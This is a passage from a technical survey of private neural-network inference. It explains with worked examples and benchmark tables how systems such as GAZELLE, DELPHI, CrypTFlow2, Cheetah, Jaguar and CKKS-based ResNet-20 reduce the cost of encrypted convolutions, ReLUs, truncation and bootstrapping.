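Most of this work is the same no matter how far the slots move, so the server can do it once and reuse the result for several rotations of the same ciphertext, a technique called hoisting. The shared part takes 231 microseconds and each rotation then takes 35, compared with 268 for a rotation on its own. In the earlier example of a 3×3 convolution with 16 input and 16 output channels, the server makes 64 shifted copies from eight ciphertexts. With hoisting, this takes about 4 milliseconds instead of 17.

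But each of those ciphertexts contains two channels, and the server has to add up results from both. In one of GAZELLE's layouts, this requires another 64 rotations, which take 17 milliseconds because each is on a different ciphertext and hoisting doesn't help. By these timings, the rotations take 21 milliseconds in total, and the 1,152 multiplications take 12. Later protocols encode the convolution so that it needs no rotations.

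The effect of the arrangement is even clearer in fully connected layers. Suppose a layer has 1,024 inputs and 128 outputs. The naive method computes each output as a separate dot product, as LoLa does in its slowest CIFAR-10 layer. Each dot product takes ten rotations, so the layer takes 1,280, and every output ends up in its own ciphertext.

The diagonal method, which Shai Halevi and Victor Shoup described in 2014, arranges the weights so that all the products for one output are in the same slot. The server can then add them without further rotations. It has to rotate the input 1,023 times to line it up with the weights, but these are all rotations of one ciphertext, so hoisting makes them much faster. All the outputs end up in one ciphertext, but with only 128 outputs, most of its slots are wasted.

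GAZELLE's hybrid method uses these slots to hold partial sums. For example, suppose a ciphertext's four slots hold the inputs [2, 0, 3, 1]. The layer has two outputs, with weights [1, 4, 2, 5] and [3, 0, 1, 2], so the correct results are 13 and 11.

The server takes weights alternately from the two rows, moving one column to the right each time, which gives [1, 0, 2, 2]. It multiplies the inputs by these weights to get [2, 0, 6, 2]. It then rotates the inputs by one place to get [0, 3, 1, 2] and multiplies them by the remaining weights, arranged as [4, 1, 5, 3], to get [0, 3, 5, 6]. The two products add up to [2, 3, 11, 8]. Each output is now the sum of two entries, 2 + 11 for the first and 3 + 8 for the second. The server adds a copy of the vector, rotated by two places, to the original, which gives [13, 11, 13, 11].

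This took two rotations instead of the four the naive method would have taken. The difference is much greater in the larger layer, which has 2,048 slots per ciphertext.

| Method | Rotations of the input | Other rotations | Multiplications | Milliseconds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Naive | 0 | 1,280 | 128 | 880.0 |
| Diagonal | 1,023 | 0 | 1,024 | 192.4 |
| Hybrid | 63 | 4 | 64 | 16.2 |

The hybrid method is 54 times faster than the naive one and 12 times faster than the diagonal one, although all three compute the same outputs with the same weights.

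### How much faster than CryptoNets?

Juvekar and colleagues compared complete networks and listed preparation time separately from online time, which starts once the client's image is available. The MiniONN figures come from Liu and colleagues.

| Network | System | Preparation, seconds | Online, seconds | Total traffic, megabytes |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST, squares | CryptoNets | 0 | 297.5 | 372.2 |
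| MNIST, squares | MiniONN | 0.88 | 0.40 | 47.6 |
| MNIST, squares | GAZELLE | 0 | 0.03 | 0.5 |
| MNIST, ReLU and max pooling | MiniONN | 3.58 | 5.74 | 657.5 |
| MNIST, ReLU and max pooling | GAZELLE | 0.48 | 0.33 | 70.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ReLU | MiniONN | 472 | 72 | 9,272 |
| CIFAR-10, ReLU | GAZELLE | 9.34 | 3.56 | 1,236 |

GAZELLE is almost 10,000 times faster than CryptoNets at classifying a single digit. However, the network used in this comparison has squares instead of ReLUs, so GAZELLE could replace the garbled circuits with a short exchange of ciphertexts. The client and server were also in the same data centre, so messages arrived quickly.

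GAZELLE's advantage over CryptoNets is much smaller for a client with thousands of images. CryptoNets can process about 4,100 images in one run, at an average of 0.07 seconds per image, a little over twice GAZELLE's time.

On CIFAR-10, GAZELLE took 12.9 seconds in total on the network for which Liu and colleagues reported 81.61 percent accuracy, while LoLa took 730 seconds on a network with 74.1 percent accuracy.

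This network has 173,056 ReLUs. In GAZELLE's measurements, preparing one ReLU took about 5.4 kilobytes of traffic, or 940 megabytes for the whole network, which matches the preparation traffic that Juvekar and colleagues reported. The ReLUs also account for nearly all of the other 296 megabytes, so the convolutions added very little traffic.

### DELPHI: encrypted work before the image exists

GAZELLE can prepare its garbled circuits in advance, but it can't do the homomorphic encryption until the client's image arrives. Lehmkuhl, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020), in *DELPHI*, do both in advance. In MiniONN, the server encrypts its weights and the client multiplies them by random numbers. DELPHI reverses these roles. The client encrypts the random numbers and the server multiplies them by its weights, so DELPHI can use GAZELLE's fast methods.

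In an example, again modulo 100, the server has a single weight, w = 3, and the client's input will be x = 7. Before the client has an image, it picks a random number, r = 40, and sends it to the server encrypted. The server picks its own random number, s = 25, computes 3 × 40 − 25 = 95 under encryption, and returns the result, which the client decrypts and stores.

Once the client knows x, it sends x − r = 7 − 40 = −33, which is 67 modulo 100. The server uses ordinary arithmetic to compute 3 × 67 + 25 = 226, which reduces to 26. The server's 26 and the client's 95 add up to 121, which reduces to 21, the value of 3 × 7.

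This works for any numbers because the random parts cancel out. The server's share is w(x − r) + s, and the client's is wr − s. Their sum is

w(x − r) + s + wr − s = wx − wr + wr = wx.

The same derivation applies to a whole layer if w is a matrix and x, r and s are vectors. The server receives only x − r, which looks random to anyone who doesn't know r. The client receives only wr − s, in which s hides the weights.

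The derivation requires w(x − r) to equal wx − wr, which is true of every linear layer but not of ReLU. For example, ReLU(7 − 10) is 0, while ReLU(7) − ReLU(10) is −3. DELPHI therefore still needs garbled circuits for ReLU. Each circuit adds the two shares, applies ReLU and subtracts the random number the client has already chosen for the next layer. The server receives the result as the next layer's masked input, so the client doesn't have to encrypt anything at this stage.

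The team tested DELPHI on ResNet-32, a 32-layer network, with CIFAR-100, a dataset of 32×32-pixel photographs in 100 classes. GAZELLE needed about 82 seconds and 600 megabytes per image. DELPHI's treatment of the linear layers reduced this to about 13 seconds and 350 megabytes. Because the online linear step uses ordinary arithmetic, the server can run it on a graphics processor.

These figures leave out most of the preparation. Garimella, Jha and colleagues (2021) found in *CRYPTONITE* that the garbled circuits for running ResNet-32 on one image take up 5.3 gigabytes.

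To reduce the number of garbled circuits, DELPHI has a planner that replaces some ReLUs with quadratic functions, which the two parties can compute with multiplication triples. The company sets a minimum accuracy, and the planner trains many versions of the network to find which layers don't need ReLU. Lehmkuhl and colleagues made this training more stable by limiting gradient size and introducing the quadratics gradually.

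DELPHI's fastest network lost less than 2 percent in accuracy. Removing ReLUs from the same kind of layers without substituting quadratics caused a loss of more than 10 percent, so the quadratics helped preserve accuracy. Replacing every ReLU reduces accuracy much more. *Flash* (2024) reports that ResNet-32's accuracy on CIFAR-100 falls from 70.01 percent to 29.56 percent if all its activation functions become x². With the planner, DELPHI was about 22 times faster than GAZELLE and used a ninth of the communication.

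### What a garbled ReLU costs

Garimella, Ghodsi and colleagues (2022) measured DELPHI's entire protocol, including the preparation, in *Characterizing and Optimizing End-to-End Systems for Private Inference*. They ran the client's software on a small Intel Atom board to represent an ordinary user's device, whereas earlier studies had run it on powerful servers.

They found that the client has to store 18.2 kilobytes for every garbled ReLU. GAZELLE's circuits were less than a third of this size, so the figure depends on the implementation. But even a small network has a great many ReLUs. ResNet-20, a common test network for CIFAR-10, has seven layers of 16,384 ReLUs, six of 8,192 and six of 4,096:

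7 × 16,384 + 6 × 8,192 + 6 × 4,096 = 188,416.

At 18.2 kilobytes each, the circuits take up about 3.4 gigabytes. The first seven layers account for more than 60 percent of this, because the image is still at full size there. The client can't reuse the circuits, so a second image requires another 3.4 gigabytes.

The storage grows with the size of the image. ResNet-18 has fewer layers than ResNet-20 but far more channels, and it has 2,228,224 ReLUs on TinyImageNet, whose images are 64×64 pixels. Garimella and colleagues put the storage at 41 gigabytes per image. *Towards Fast and Scalable Private Inference* (Mo, Garimella and colleagues, 2023) gives 498 gigabytes for the same network on ImageNet, whose images are larger.

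The ImageNet figure is higher than it would be for an ordinary ResNet-18 because the group had removed the steps that normally shrink the image in the first layers. This left the network with about 27 million ReLUs instead of about 2.3 million. With 2.3 million, the circuits would take around 42 gigabytes.

The time for one TinyImageNet image on ResNet-18 divides up as follows, in seconds, with a wireless connection of one gigabit per second.

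| Phase | Garbled circuits | Homomorphic encryption | Ordinary arithmetic | Communication | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Preparation | 25.1 | 1,080 | 0 | 704 | 1,809 |
| Online | 200 | 0 | 0.61 | 42.5 | 243 |
| Total | 225 | 1,080 | 0.61 | 747 | 2,052 |

DELPHI reduced the online time for the linear layers to 0.61 seconds, but preparation still includes 18 minutes of homomorphic encryption. The garbled circuits take much less computing time, 225 seconds in total, but account for most of the communication and almost all of the storage.

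Whether the preparation delays the client depends on how often it sends an image. Garimella and colleagues simulated a client with 128 gigabytes of storage, enough to prepare for three images. When the client sent a request every two hours on average, it sometimes had to wait for the preparation because the requests came at irregular intervals. When it sent one every 30 minutes, it had to wait for earlier requests to finish and for the full preparation for every image. A client with 32 gigabytes couldn't store the circuits for even one image, so it could never prepare in advance.

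The team's main remedy was to swap roles, so that the client makes the garbled circuits and the server stores and evaluates them. This reduced the client's storage from 41 gigabytes to 8. It also cut circuit evaluation time from 200 seconds to 11, because the server is much faster than the Atom board. But making the circuits now took the client 383 seconds, and the server had to obtain its input labels by oblivious transfer while the client waited. The online phase was still about twice as fast.

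DELPHI's design also allowed faster homomorphic encryption. In GAZELLE, the server can't start on a layer until it has the results of the previous one. DELPHI's random vectors don't depend on each other, so the server can process all the layers in parallel on separate processor cores. This reduced the time for homomorphic encryption from 1,080 seconds to 141. Parallel processing and a better division of the wireless bandwidth between uploads and downloads cut the total time for one image from 2,052 seconds to 1,052.

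Garimella and colleagues then estimated the effect of faster hardware. If special chips made garbled circuits 100 times faster and homomorphic encryption 1,000 times faster, one image would still take 492 seconds, nearly all of it spent on communication. Ten times the bandwidth would cut this to 54 seconds, and also removing nine-tenths of the ReLUs would cut it to 6. *DeepShare* (2025) later removed a larger share, reducing ResNet-18 on TinyImageNet from nearly 2 million ReLUs to 30,000, with accuracy falling from 65.48 percent to 62.8.

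## Cheaper convolutions and ReLUs in two-party inference, 2020–2026

Until 2020, two-party protocols that hid the intermediate values had run only on small images, such as those in MNIST and CIFAR-10. Networks that sort ImageNet photographs into a thousand classes usually take images of 224×224 pixels, which have 49 times as many pixels as CIFAR-10 images. *CrypTFlow2* (Rathee, Rathee and colleagues, 2020) presented the first such protocols that could run these larger networks, including ResNet-50. Its main change was to replace garbled circuits with a much smaller protocol built from oblivious transfer.

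### Comparing two private numbers

The protocol starts from the millionaires' problem, in which two people want to know who is richer without revealing their wealth. Suppose the server holds 6, the client holds 7, and they want to check whether the server's number is smaller. In binary, the numbers are 0110 and 0111. Each party splits its number into two-bit blocks, so the server has 01 and 10, and the client has 01 and 11.

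The server's second block, 10, is 2 in binary. The client's second block could be 0, 1, 2 or 3, so the server prepares an answer for each case, which is 1 if the server's block is smaller and 0 otherwise. The answers are 0, 0, 0 and 1. The server then draws a random bit and flips all the answers if the bit is 1. Here it is 1, so the answers become 1, 1, 1 and 0. The client gets the answer for its own block, 3, by an oblivious transfer with four messages instead of two. It receives 0, and the server keeps its random bit, 1. The two bits differ, which means the server's block is smaller, but neither party can tell this from its own bit. The same transfer also gives them shares of whether the two blocks are equal.

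The server's number is smaller if its first block is smaller, or if the first blocks are equal and its second block is smaller. Here the first blocks are both 01 and the server's second block is smaller, so the answer is yes. The parties apply this rule to their shared bits, using multiplication triples for single bits. Longer numbers have more blocks, which the parties combine in pairs until one answer is left.

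To apply ReLU to a shared number, the parties need its sign. In the earlier example modulo 16, the shares 12 and 11 stood for 7, and the shares 12 and 15 stood for −5. The first of a number's four bits is 1 if the number is negative. In binary, the shares 12, 11 and 15 are 1100, 1011 and 1111. They all start with 1, and two 1s in the first position cancel out modulo 16, so the sign depends on whether adding the other three bits carries a 1 into the first position.

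For 12 and 11, the last three bits are 4 and 3. They add up to 7, the largest number that fits in three bits, so nothing carries over and the result is positive. For 12 and 15, the last three bits are 4 and 7, which add up to 11, so a 1 carries over and the result is negative. The sum of 4 and the other party's number exceeds 7 exactly when that number is greater than 3, so the parties can use the protocol above to compare these two private numbers. With two more oblivious transfers, they multiply the shared number by the shared result of the sign test, which gives them shares of the number if it is positive and of zero otherwise.

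Rathee and colleagues put the communication for a 32-bit ReLU at 3,298 bits, compared with 32,256 for a garbled circuit. With the arithmetic modulo a prime that GAZELLE and DELPHI use, it is 5,288 bits compared with 72,960. The new protocol needs seven rounds instead of two, but all the ReLUs in a layer can share these rounds. ResNet-50 has 49 ReLU layers, so over a connection with a 40-millisecond round trip, the five extra rounds per layer add at most about ten seconds in total.

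CrypTFlow2 can use either oblivious transfer or homomorphic encryption for convolutions. Homomorphic encryption was always faster over a slow connection because it sends less data, but neither was consistently faster over a fast one.

Running ResNet-50 was possible but still very slow, and it required a lot of communication. *Cheetah* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2022) reports that CrypTFlow2 might need over 15 minutes and over 30 gigabytes of traffic for one image. When the Cheetah team reran CrypTFlow2 with a newer encryption library, it took 759 seconds over a wide-area network and used 29.2 gigabytes of traffic.

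### Convolution as a product of polynomials

Most of Cheetah's speed-up in the linear layers comes from avoiding rotations. A BFV ciphertext encrypts a polynomial, and an additional encoding can give that polynomial slots, so that multiplying two polynomials multiplies their slots one by one. Ordinary polynomial multiplication already adds up products as a convolution requires, so Cheetah skips this encoding and uses the coefficients directly.

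Suppose the input is (1, 2, 3) and the kernel is (4, 5). The convolution should give 1 × 4 + 2 × 5 = 14 and 2 × 4 + 3 × 5 = 23. The client writes its input as the polynomial 1 + 2X + 3X² and encrypts it. The server writes the kernel in reverse order, as 5 + 4X, and multiplies:

(1 + 2X + 3X²)(5 + 4X) = 5 + 14X + 23X² + 12X³.

The coefficients of X and X² are the two outputs. Reversing the kernel puts all the products for one output at the same power of X. Multiplying two terms adds their exponents, and from one pixel to the next, the pixel's exponent rises by one while the matching weight's exponent falls by one, so their sum stays the same.

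The other two coefficients, 5 and 12, are the single products 1 × 5 and 3 × 4, so they would reveal both weights to a client that knew its pixels. The server therefore extracts only the coefficients of X and X², masks them as in GAZELLE, and sends them as separate small ciphertexts. The client then decrypts only a share of each output. The masking also hides the ciphertext's noise, which could otherwise leak information about the weights.

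For an image with C channels of H rows and W columns, the client places the channels one after another, row by row. The pixel in channel c, row i and column j becomes the coefficient of X to the power

cHW + iW + j.

For output channel d, the server places the weight for input channel c and kernel position (m, n) at the power

O − dCHW − cHW − mW − n,

where O is a constant large enough to prevent negative exponents. To compute the output at position (i, j), the convolution multiplies this weight by the pixel in row i + m and column j + n. The exponent of their product is

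cHW + (i + m)W + (j + n) + O − dCHW − cHW − mW − n = O − dCHW + iW + j.

Because c, m and n cancel out, the products from all input channels and kernel positions add up in the same coefficient. Each output has its own coefficient.

Cheetah's polynomials have 4,096 coefficients, so it has to split larger layers. The earlier example, a 3×3 convolution with 16 input and 16 output channels on a 32×32 image, needs 64 polynomial multiplications if the border of zeros is left out. GAZELLE, whose ciphertexts are half as long, needs 1,152 multiplications and 128 rotations.

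The number of multiplications also no longer depends on the size of the kernel. Huang and colleagues timed a layer with the same shape as the first one in ResNet-50, over a fast connection. Increasing the kernel size from 3×3 to 7×7 raised CrypTFlow2's time from 7.1 to 25.5 seconds, while Cheetah's stayed at 1.3 seconds.

Because coefficients, unlike slots, don't require a prime modulus, Cheetah uses shares modulo a power of two throughout, which makes comparisons more efficient. It also uses a newer form of OT extension, often called silent OT, in which the parties generate most of the random material locally instead of exchanging it. For 65,536 comparisons, traffic fell from 31.6 to 2.7 megabytes.

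With these changes, Cheetah ran ResNet-50 in under 2.5 minutes over a wide-area network, with about 2.3 gigabytes of traffic. On the much smaller ResNet-32, it took 16 seconds with 0.11 gigabytes of traffic, compared with about 200 seconds and 6.5 gigabytes for DELPHI. The DELPHI figures include preparation, which Cheetah doesn't separate from the rest.

### Two kinds of rounding error

These protocols work with whole numbers, so they store a fraction by multiplying it by a power of two and rounding. With two fractional bits, the factor is 4, so 1.5 becomes 6 and 1.75 becomes 7. Their product is 42, which has four fractional bits and stands for 42/16 = 2.625. To get back to two fractional bits, the parties divide by 4 and round down, which gives 10, or 2.5. Without this step, called truncation, the numbers would grow with every layer until they no longer fit.

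Truncating a shared number is difficult. The method with the least overhead, which SecureML introduced, requires no messages because each party truncates its own share. Suppose the parties work modulo 256 and hold 202 and 96 as shares of 42. The second party subtracts 256 from its share to get −160. Each party then divides by 4, which gives 50 (rounded down from 50.5) and −40. These add up to 10, the correct result.

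Other shares of the same number can give a small rounding error. If the shares are 200 and 98, the parties get 50 and −39, because the second party rounds −158/4 = −39.5 towards zero. The sum is 11, which is one too high.

A much larger error occurs if the shares add up to 42 without passing 256. Shares of 30 and 12 become 7 and −61, so the result is −54 instead of 10. This happens if the first party's random share is at most 42, so the probability is about 42/256, or 16 percent. Real systems make this error far less likely by using a modulus much larger than the numbers.

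Huang and colleagues estimate that the probability is about 2^−19 with DELPHI's 41-bit numbers, or one in 524,288. But the first convolution in ResNet-50 has 112 × 112 × 64 outputs, and therefore needs about 800,000 truncations. The probability of at least one large error in this layer is

1 − (1 − 2^−19)^800,000 ≈ 0.78.

A single error of this kind can spread through the later layers and ruin the prediction. This was less of a problem for earlier systems because their networks were small.

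CrypTFlow2 corrects both kinds of error, so its results match ordinary fixed-point arithmetic bit for bit. This takes 4,310 bits of traffic for a typical 32-bit truncation, more than the ReLU takes. According to Huang and colleagues, truncation accounted for more than half of CrypTFlow2's traffic.

Cheetah corrects only the large errors. With 12 fractional bits, an error of one in the last place is 1/4,096, too small to matter unless two classes have almost equal scores. In a test with about 1,000 ImageNet photographs on SqueezeNet, a compact network, Cheetah and CrypTFlow2 chose the same class every time. Truncation after a ReLU takes especially little traffic, only 16 bits, because both parties already know that the number isn't negative.

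### Fewer ReLUs, or cheaper ones

Other groups kept DELPHI's garbled circuits and changed the networks. *DeepReDuce* (Jha, Ghodsi and colleagues, 2021) removes ReLUs without replacing them. It relies on the observation that some ReLUs contribute much more to accuracy than others.

ResNet-18 has four stages, each with smaller images and more channels than the one before. Jha and colleagues trained versions of it for CIFAR-100 with ReLUs in only one stage. Keeping the 262,000 ReLUs of the first stage gave 61.9 percent accuracy, while keeping the 66,000 of the third gave 67.4 percent. With no ReLUs, accuracy was 18.5 percent.

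DeepReDuce therefore begins by removing all ReLUs from the least useful stage, usually the first. It then removes them from alternate layers in the remaining stages and, if necessary, reduces the number of channels or the image size. Finally, it trains the reduced network to imitate the original, a technique called distillation. Some results for ResNet-18 follow, with online times measured using DELPHI's protocol.

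| Dataset | ReLUs | Accuracy, percent | Online time, seconds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-100 | 557,000 (original) | 74.46 | not given |
| CIFAR-100 | 229,000 | 76.22 | 4.61 |
| CIFAR-100 | 115,000 | 74.72 | 2.38 |
| CIFAR-100 | 28,700 | 68.68 | 0.74 |
| CIFAR-100 | 12,300 | 64.97 | 0.45 |
| TinyImageNet | 2,228,000 (original) | 61.28 | not given |
| TinyImageNet | 459,000 | 62.26 | 8.87 |
| TinyImageNet | 115,000 | 56.18 | 2.47 |
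| TinyImageNet | 28,700 | 47.55 | 0.68 |

Some reduced networks are more accurate than the original, but only the reduced ones were trained with distillation. On both datasets, about four-fifths of the network's ReLUs could be removed without accuracy falling below the original's. Deeper cuts lowered accuracy considerably, but later methods did better. On TinyImageNet, DeepShare reached 62.8 percent with 30,000 ReLUs, while DeepReDuce, four years earlier, reached 47.55 percent with almost the same number.

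Removing a ReLU between two convolutions also lets the server merge them into one, which makes the network shallower. *Making Models Shallow Again* (2023) presents a method that learns during training to replace each block of layers whose ReLUs matter little with a shallow one. Compared with earlier methods, it reduced the number of ReLUs by a factor of up to 1.73 and the depth by a factor of up to 1.6, without a significant loss of accuracy.

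*Circa* (Ghodsi, Jha and colleagues, 2021) keeps the ReLUs but reduces the computation each one needs by allowing occasional errors. It computes ReLU by multiplying the input by 1 or 0, depending on the input's sign. The garbled circuit only has to find the sign, and the parties use a triple to multiply.

Finding the sign exactly would still require the circuit to add the two shares and reduce the sum modulo a prime p. Circa's circuit instead compares one share with p minus the other. This gives the wrong sign with probability |x|/p, which is tiny because the values in a network are small compared with p. The circuit also ignores the last k bits of both numbers, so a positive x below 2^k becomes zero with probability (2^k − x)/2^k. If the circuit ignores four bits, for example, an input of 4 becomes zero 75 percent of the time, but this does not happen to inputs of 16 or more.

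Ghodsi and colleagues found that networks could tolerate such faults in more than 10 percent of their ReLUs without losing accuracy. The faults mostly affect values close to zero. Circa reduced storage by a factor of up to 4.7 and running time by a factor of up to 3. Networks that DeepReDuce had already reduced ran 1.8 times faster with Circa.

*AESPA* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2022) goes further and replaces every ReLU with a quadratic polynomial. It builds the quadratic from Hermite polynomials, which suit inputs with a bell-shaped distribution. For such inputs, the best quadratic approximation of ReLU is about 0.2 + 0.5x + 0.2x². AESPA normalises each Hermite term separately during training, which helps prevent the exploding values seen in earlier quadratic networks.

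Whether the method is usable depends heavily on the network. On CIFAR-100, ResNet-18's accuracy fell only from 77.93 percent to 77.40, and its online time in DELPHI fell from 12.3 seconds to 0.29. The accuracy of ResNet-32, which is deeper and has fewer channels, fell from 71.66 percent to 63.98 on CIFAR-100 and from 55.06 to 43.04 on TinyImageNet. The 63.98 percent is still much better than the 29.56 percent that ResNet-32 reached on CIFAR-100 with plain squares.

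The reported speed-ups of DeepReDuce, Circa and AESPA are all relative to garbled circuits in DELPHI, and would be much smaller in Cheetah. *Jaguar* (Jeong, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Cheetah runs ResNet-50 over a fast connection, ReLUs take 17.7 of the 120.8 seconds. Removing every ReLU would therefore reduce the running time by only about 15 percent, unless it also allowed convolutions, which take 96.7 seconds, to be merged.

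### Convolutions without polynomial multiplication

Jaguar is designed to speed up these convolutions. Software for homomorphic encryption usually multiplies long polynomials with the number-theoretic transform (NTT), an exact-integer version of the fast Fourier transform. Jeong and colleagues found that these transforms took 68 percent of Cheetah's convolution time. The transforms also require arithmetic modulo a prime, in which every multiplication involves a slow reduction step.

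Jaguar multiplies the encrypted polynomial by one weight at a time. For the input (1, 2, 3) and the kernel (4, 5), the server multiplies the input by 5 to get the coefficients (5, 10, 15, 0). It then shifts the input by one place, multiplies it by 4 to get (0, 4, 8, 12), and adds the two results to get (5, 14, 23, 12), as before. Shifting coefficients takes much less computation than rotating slots because the client's key can still decrypt the shifted ciphertext.

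This method needs no transforms on the server, so the modulus can be a power of two, here 2^54. Reducing a number modulo 2^54 only requires keeping its last 54 bits.

The amount of computation now depends on the number of weights, so the method works best for large images and small kernels. For a 1×1 convolution from 128 to 512 channels on a 28×28 image, the server's computation time fell from 6.03 seconds to 0.13. For a 3×3 convolution with 512 input and 512 output channels on a 4×4 image, it rose from 1.24 seconds to 4.35. Cheetah can fit many channels this small into one polynomial and process them together.

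The new modulus also makes truncation very little work. The server drops the last nine bits of every number in the ciphertext, without exchanging messages. The client rounds away the noise before removing the last nine bits of the decrypted value, so the result is exact. Cheetah's prime moduli don't allow this, because the factor by which the encryption scales its messages has to be divisible by 2^9. Jaguar also truncates before the ReLU instead of after it, so the parties compare shorter numbers. This reduced the time for ResNet-50's ReLUs from 17.7 seconds to 7.9.

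Jeong and colleagues compared Jaguar with Cheetah and with Rhombus, which packs the results of 1×1 convolutions more tightly to reduce traffic. They used a fast connection (384 megabytes per second, 0.3-millisecond round trip) and a slow one (62.5 megabytes per second, 20-millisecond round trip). The following times are for ImageNet-sized images, with the processor's vector instructions (AVX) enabled.

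| Network | System | Fast connection, seconds | Slow connection, seconds | Traffic, mebibytes |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet-18 | Cheetah | 22.2 | 29.3 | 367 |
| ResNet-18 | Rhombus | 22.0 | 29.2 | 344 |
| ResNet-18 | Jaguar | 7.9 | 15.1 | 315 |
| ResNet-50 | Cheetah | 77.9 | 103.7 | 1,336 |
| ResNet-50 | Rhombus | 66.3 | 80.8 | 750 |
| ResNet-50 | Jaguar | 25.6 | 44.9 | 962 |
| MobileNetV2 | Cheetah | 41.0 | 61.2 | 1,043 |
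| MobileNetV2 | Rhombus | 46.8 | 68.3 | 837 |
| MobileNetV2 | Jaguar | 16.8 | 31.8 | 593 |

Jaguar is about three times as fast as Cheetah on ResNet-50 over the fast connection. The paper's headline speedup of 3.72 times comes from tests run without vector instructions, and their absence slows Cheetah more than Jaguar.

All three systems used 30-bit numbers with nine fractional bits, instead of Cheetah's default of 37 bits with 12 fractional bits. In a test with Cheetah's software on a sample of images, ResNet-50's predictions at the shorter setting matched those of the unencrypted network 96 percent of the time, compared with 97.5 percent at the default. With 29 bits, agreement fell to 8 percent, apparently because the largest values no longer fit.

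Jaguar's encryption settings provide about 130 bits of security against ordinary computers but fall short of the 128-bit standard against quantum computers. Meeting that standard would require a smaller modulus or polynomials twice as long, which would make the arithmetic slower.

Two other recent systems, Panther and SecONNds, keep the transforms but use them less often. Panther lets several ciphertexts share one of their two polynomials, which can halve the number of multiplications. SecONNds transforms the weights in advance and replaces Cheetah's comparison with one that uses triples prepared beforehand. SecONNds needs more rounds of messages than Cheetah, so its speed advantage depends on the connection. Without vector instructions and excluding triple preparation, it ran ResNet-50 in 67 seconds over the fast connection, compared with 121 for Cheetah, but both took about 143 seconds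 over the slow one. Combining SecONNds' ReLU and max pooling with Jaguar's convolutions reduced Jaguar's time over the fast connection from 32 seconds to 24.

Convolutions remain the slowest part of inference even in Jaguar. Without vector instructions, they take about 20 of the 32 seconds that ResNet-50 needs over the fast connection, and ReLUs take about eight. Over the slow connection, sending 962 mebibytes takes about 16 seconds, more than a third of the total time with vector instructions. ReLUs account for only 149 of those mebibytes, and most of the rest is ciphertexts that the client and server exchange for the convolutions.

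## Deep networks under fully homomorphic encryption, 2021–2026

Two-party protocols require the client to take part in every layer, and even Jaguar exchanges almost a gigabyte to run ResNet-50 on one photograph. With CryptoNets, the client only sent one encrypted image and received one encrypted answer. That approach stalled in 2019 because every extra layer needed larger encryption parameters. Bootstrapping removes this limit, and by 2021 it was fast and precise enough to use over a thousand times in a single run. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2021), in *Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning with Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Deep Neural Network*, used it to run ResNet-20 on encrypted CIFAR-10 images. The best earlier result they found for this dataset with a comparable encryption scheme was 77 percent accuracy.

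### Levels and rescaling in CKKS

CKKS turns a fraction into a whole number by multiplying it by a fixed scale and rounding. With a scale of 1,000, for example, 1.5 becomes 1,500 and 2.25 becomes 2,250. Their product is 3,375,000, which has a scale of 1,000,000. To restore the original scale, the server divides by 1,000, a step called rescaling. The result is 3,375, which represents 3.375. Rescaling does the same job as truncation in two-party protocols, but the server can do it alone. The encryption noise affects only the last digits of the scaled number, so CKKS treats it as one more rounding error.

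Rescaling also shrinks the ciphertext's modulus. The modulus starts as a product of many primes, most of them close to the scale, and each rescaling removes one. A ciphertext's level is the number of primes it can still lose. The server computes modulo each prime separately, because the remainders fit in 64-bit words, so operations take longer on ciphertexts at higher levels.

Lee, Kang and colleagues used a 50-bit scale and ciphertexts with 32,768 slots. They set aside 11 levels for the network and 18 for bootstrapping. The full modulus had 1,750 bits, which gave 98-bit security, below the usual standard of 128 bits. Reaching that standard would have made the system slower.

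### How bootstrapping restores the levels

Suppose a ciphertext of the number 7 has no levels left and its modulus is down to 100. The server can treat the ciphertext as if it had a large modulus again, but decryption then no longer removes multiples of 100, so the result might be 307 instead of 7. The server has to remove the 300 while it is still encrypted.

A sine wave that repeats every 100 units has the same value at 307 as at 7, and close to zero it is almost a straight line. With the right scaling, it gives

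(100 / 2π) · sin(2π · 307 / 100) ≈ 6.78,

which is close to 7. The server can approximate this wave with a polynomial. Lee, Kang and colleagues used a polynomial of degree 54 for a cosine, two formulas that double the angle, and a polynomial of degree 5 for the inverse sine, which corrects the remaining error.

The unwanted multiples are in the coefficients of the encrypted polynomial, but the server can apply a function only to the slots. It therefore moves the coefficients into slots, applies the function, and moves them back. Bootstrapping itself uses up levels because of these operations.

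Bootstrapping can also fail. The polynomial is accurate only if the unknown multiple is fairly small, and one value outside the range can ruin the whole prediction. In earlier work, the probability of this was about 2^−23 for each coefficient. The encrypted ResNet-20 needs 1,149 bootstraps, each with 2,048 coefficients, so the probability of at least one failure would be

1 − (1 − 2^−23)^(1,149 × 2,048) ≈ 0.24.

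Lee, Kang and colleagues widened the range until the probability per coefficient was below 2^−40, which reduced the risk for a complete run to about one in 470,000.

### ReLU from a sign function

Networks trained in the ordinary way need an accurate ReLU. The usual method starts from the sign function, which is 1 for positive numbers and −1 for negative ones:

ReLU(x) = x(1 + sign(x)) / 2.

If x is 3, this gives 3 × 2 / 2 = 3, and if x is −3, it gives −3 × 0 / 2 = 0.

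The sign function jumps at zero, so a single polynomial needs a very high degree to approximate it closely. Applying several lower-degree polynomials in a row takes much less computation. For example, applying f(x) = (3x − x³) / 2 repeatedly to 0.5 gives 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999. Starting from −0.5, the values approach −1 in the same way. Inputs close to zero take more steps.

Lee, Kang and colleagues used three polynomials with degrees 15, 15 and 27, chosen to keep the largest error as small as possible. Combined, they have degree 15 × 15 × 27 = 6,075. A polynomial of degree d takes about log₂(d + 1) levels, rounded up, because the server can build high powers by repeated squaring. The three polynomials therefore take 4, 4 and 5 levels. Multiplying the result by x takes one more, so a ReLU takes

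4 + 4 + 5 + 1 = 14 levels.

The division by 2 takes none because the server can halve the coefficients of the last polynomial in advance.

Without bootstrapping, ResNet-20's 19 ReLU layers would take 266 levels. With the convolutions, the modulus would need more than 14,000 bits, about eight times as many as Lee, Kang and colleagues used. Each ReLU takes 14 levels, but they had only 11, so they bootstrapped twice per ReLU, once in the middle and once at the end.

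These polynomials work only within a fixed range and grow rapidly outside it. For example, f(3) is −9, and f(−9) is 351. The largest input the group observed was 37.1, so they assumed all inputs would stay below 40 and scaled them down accordingly.

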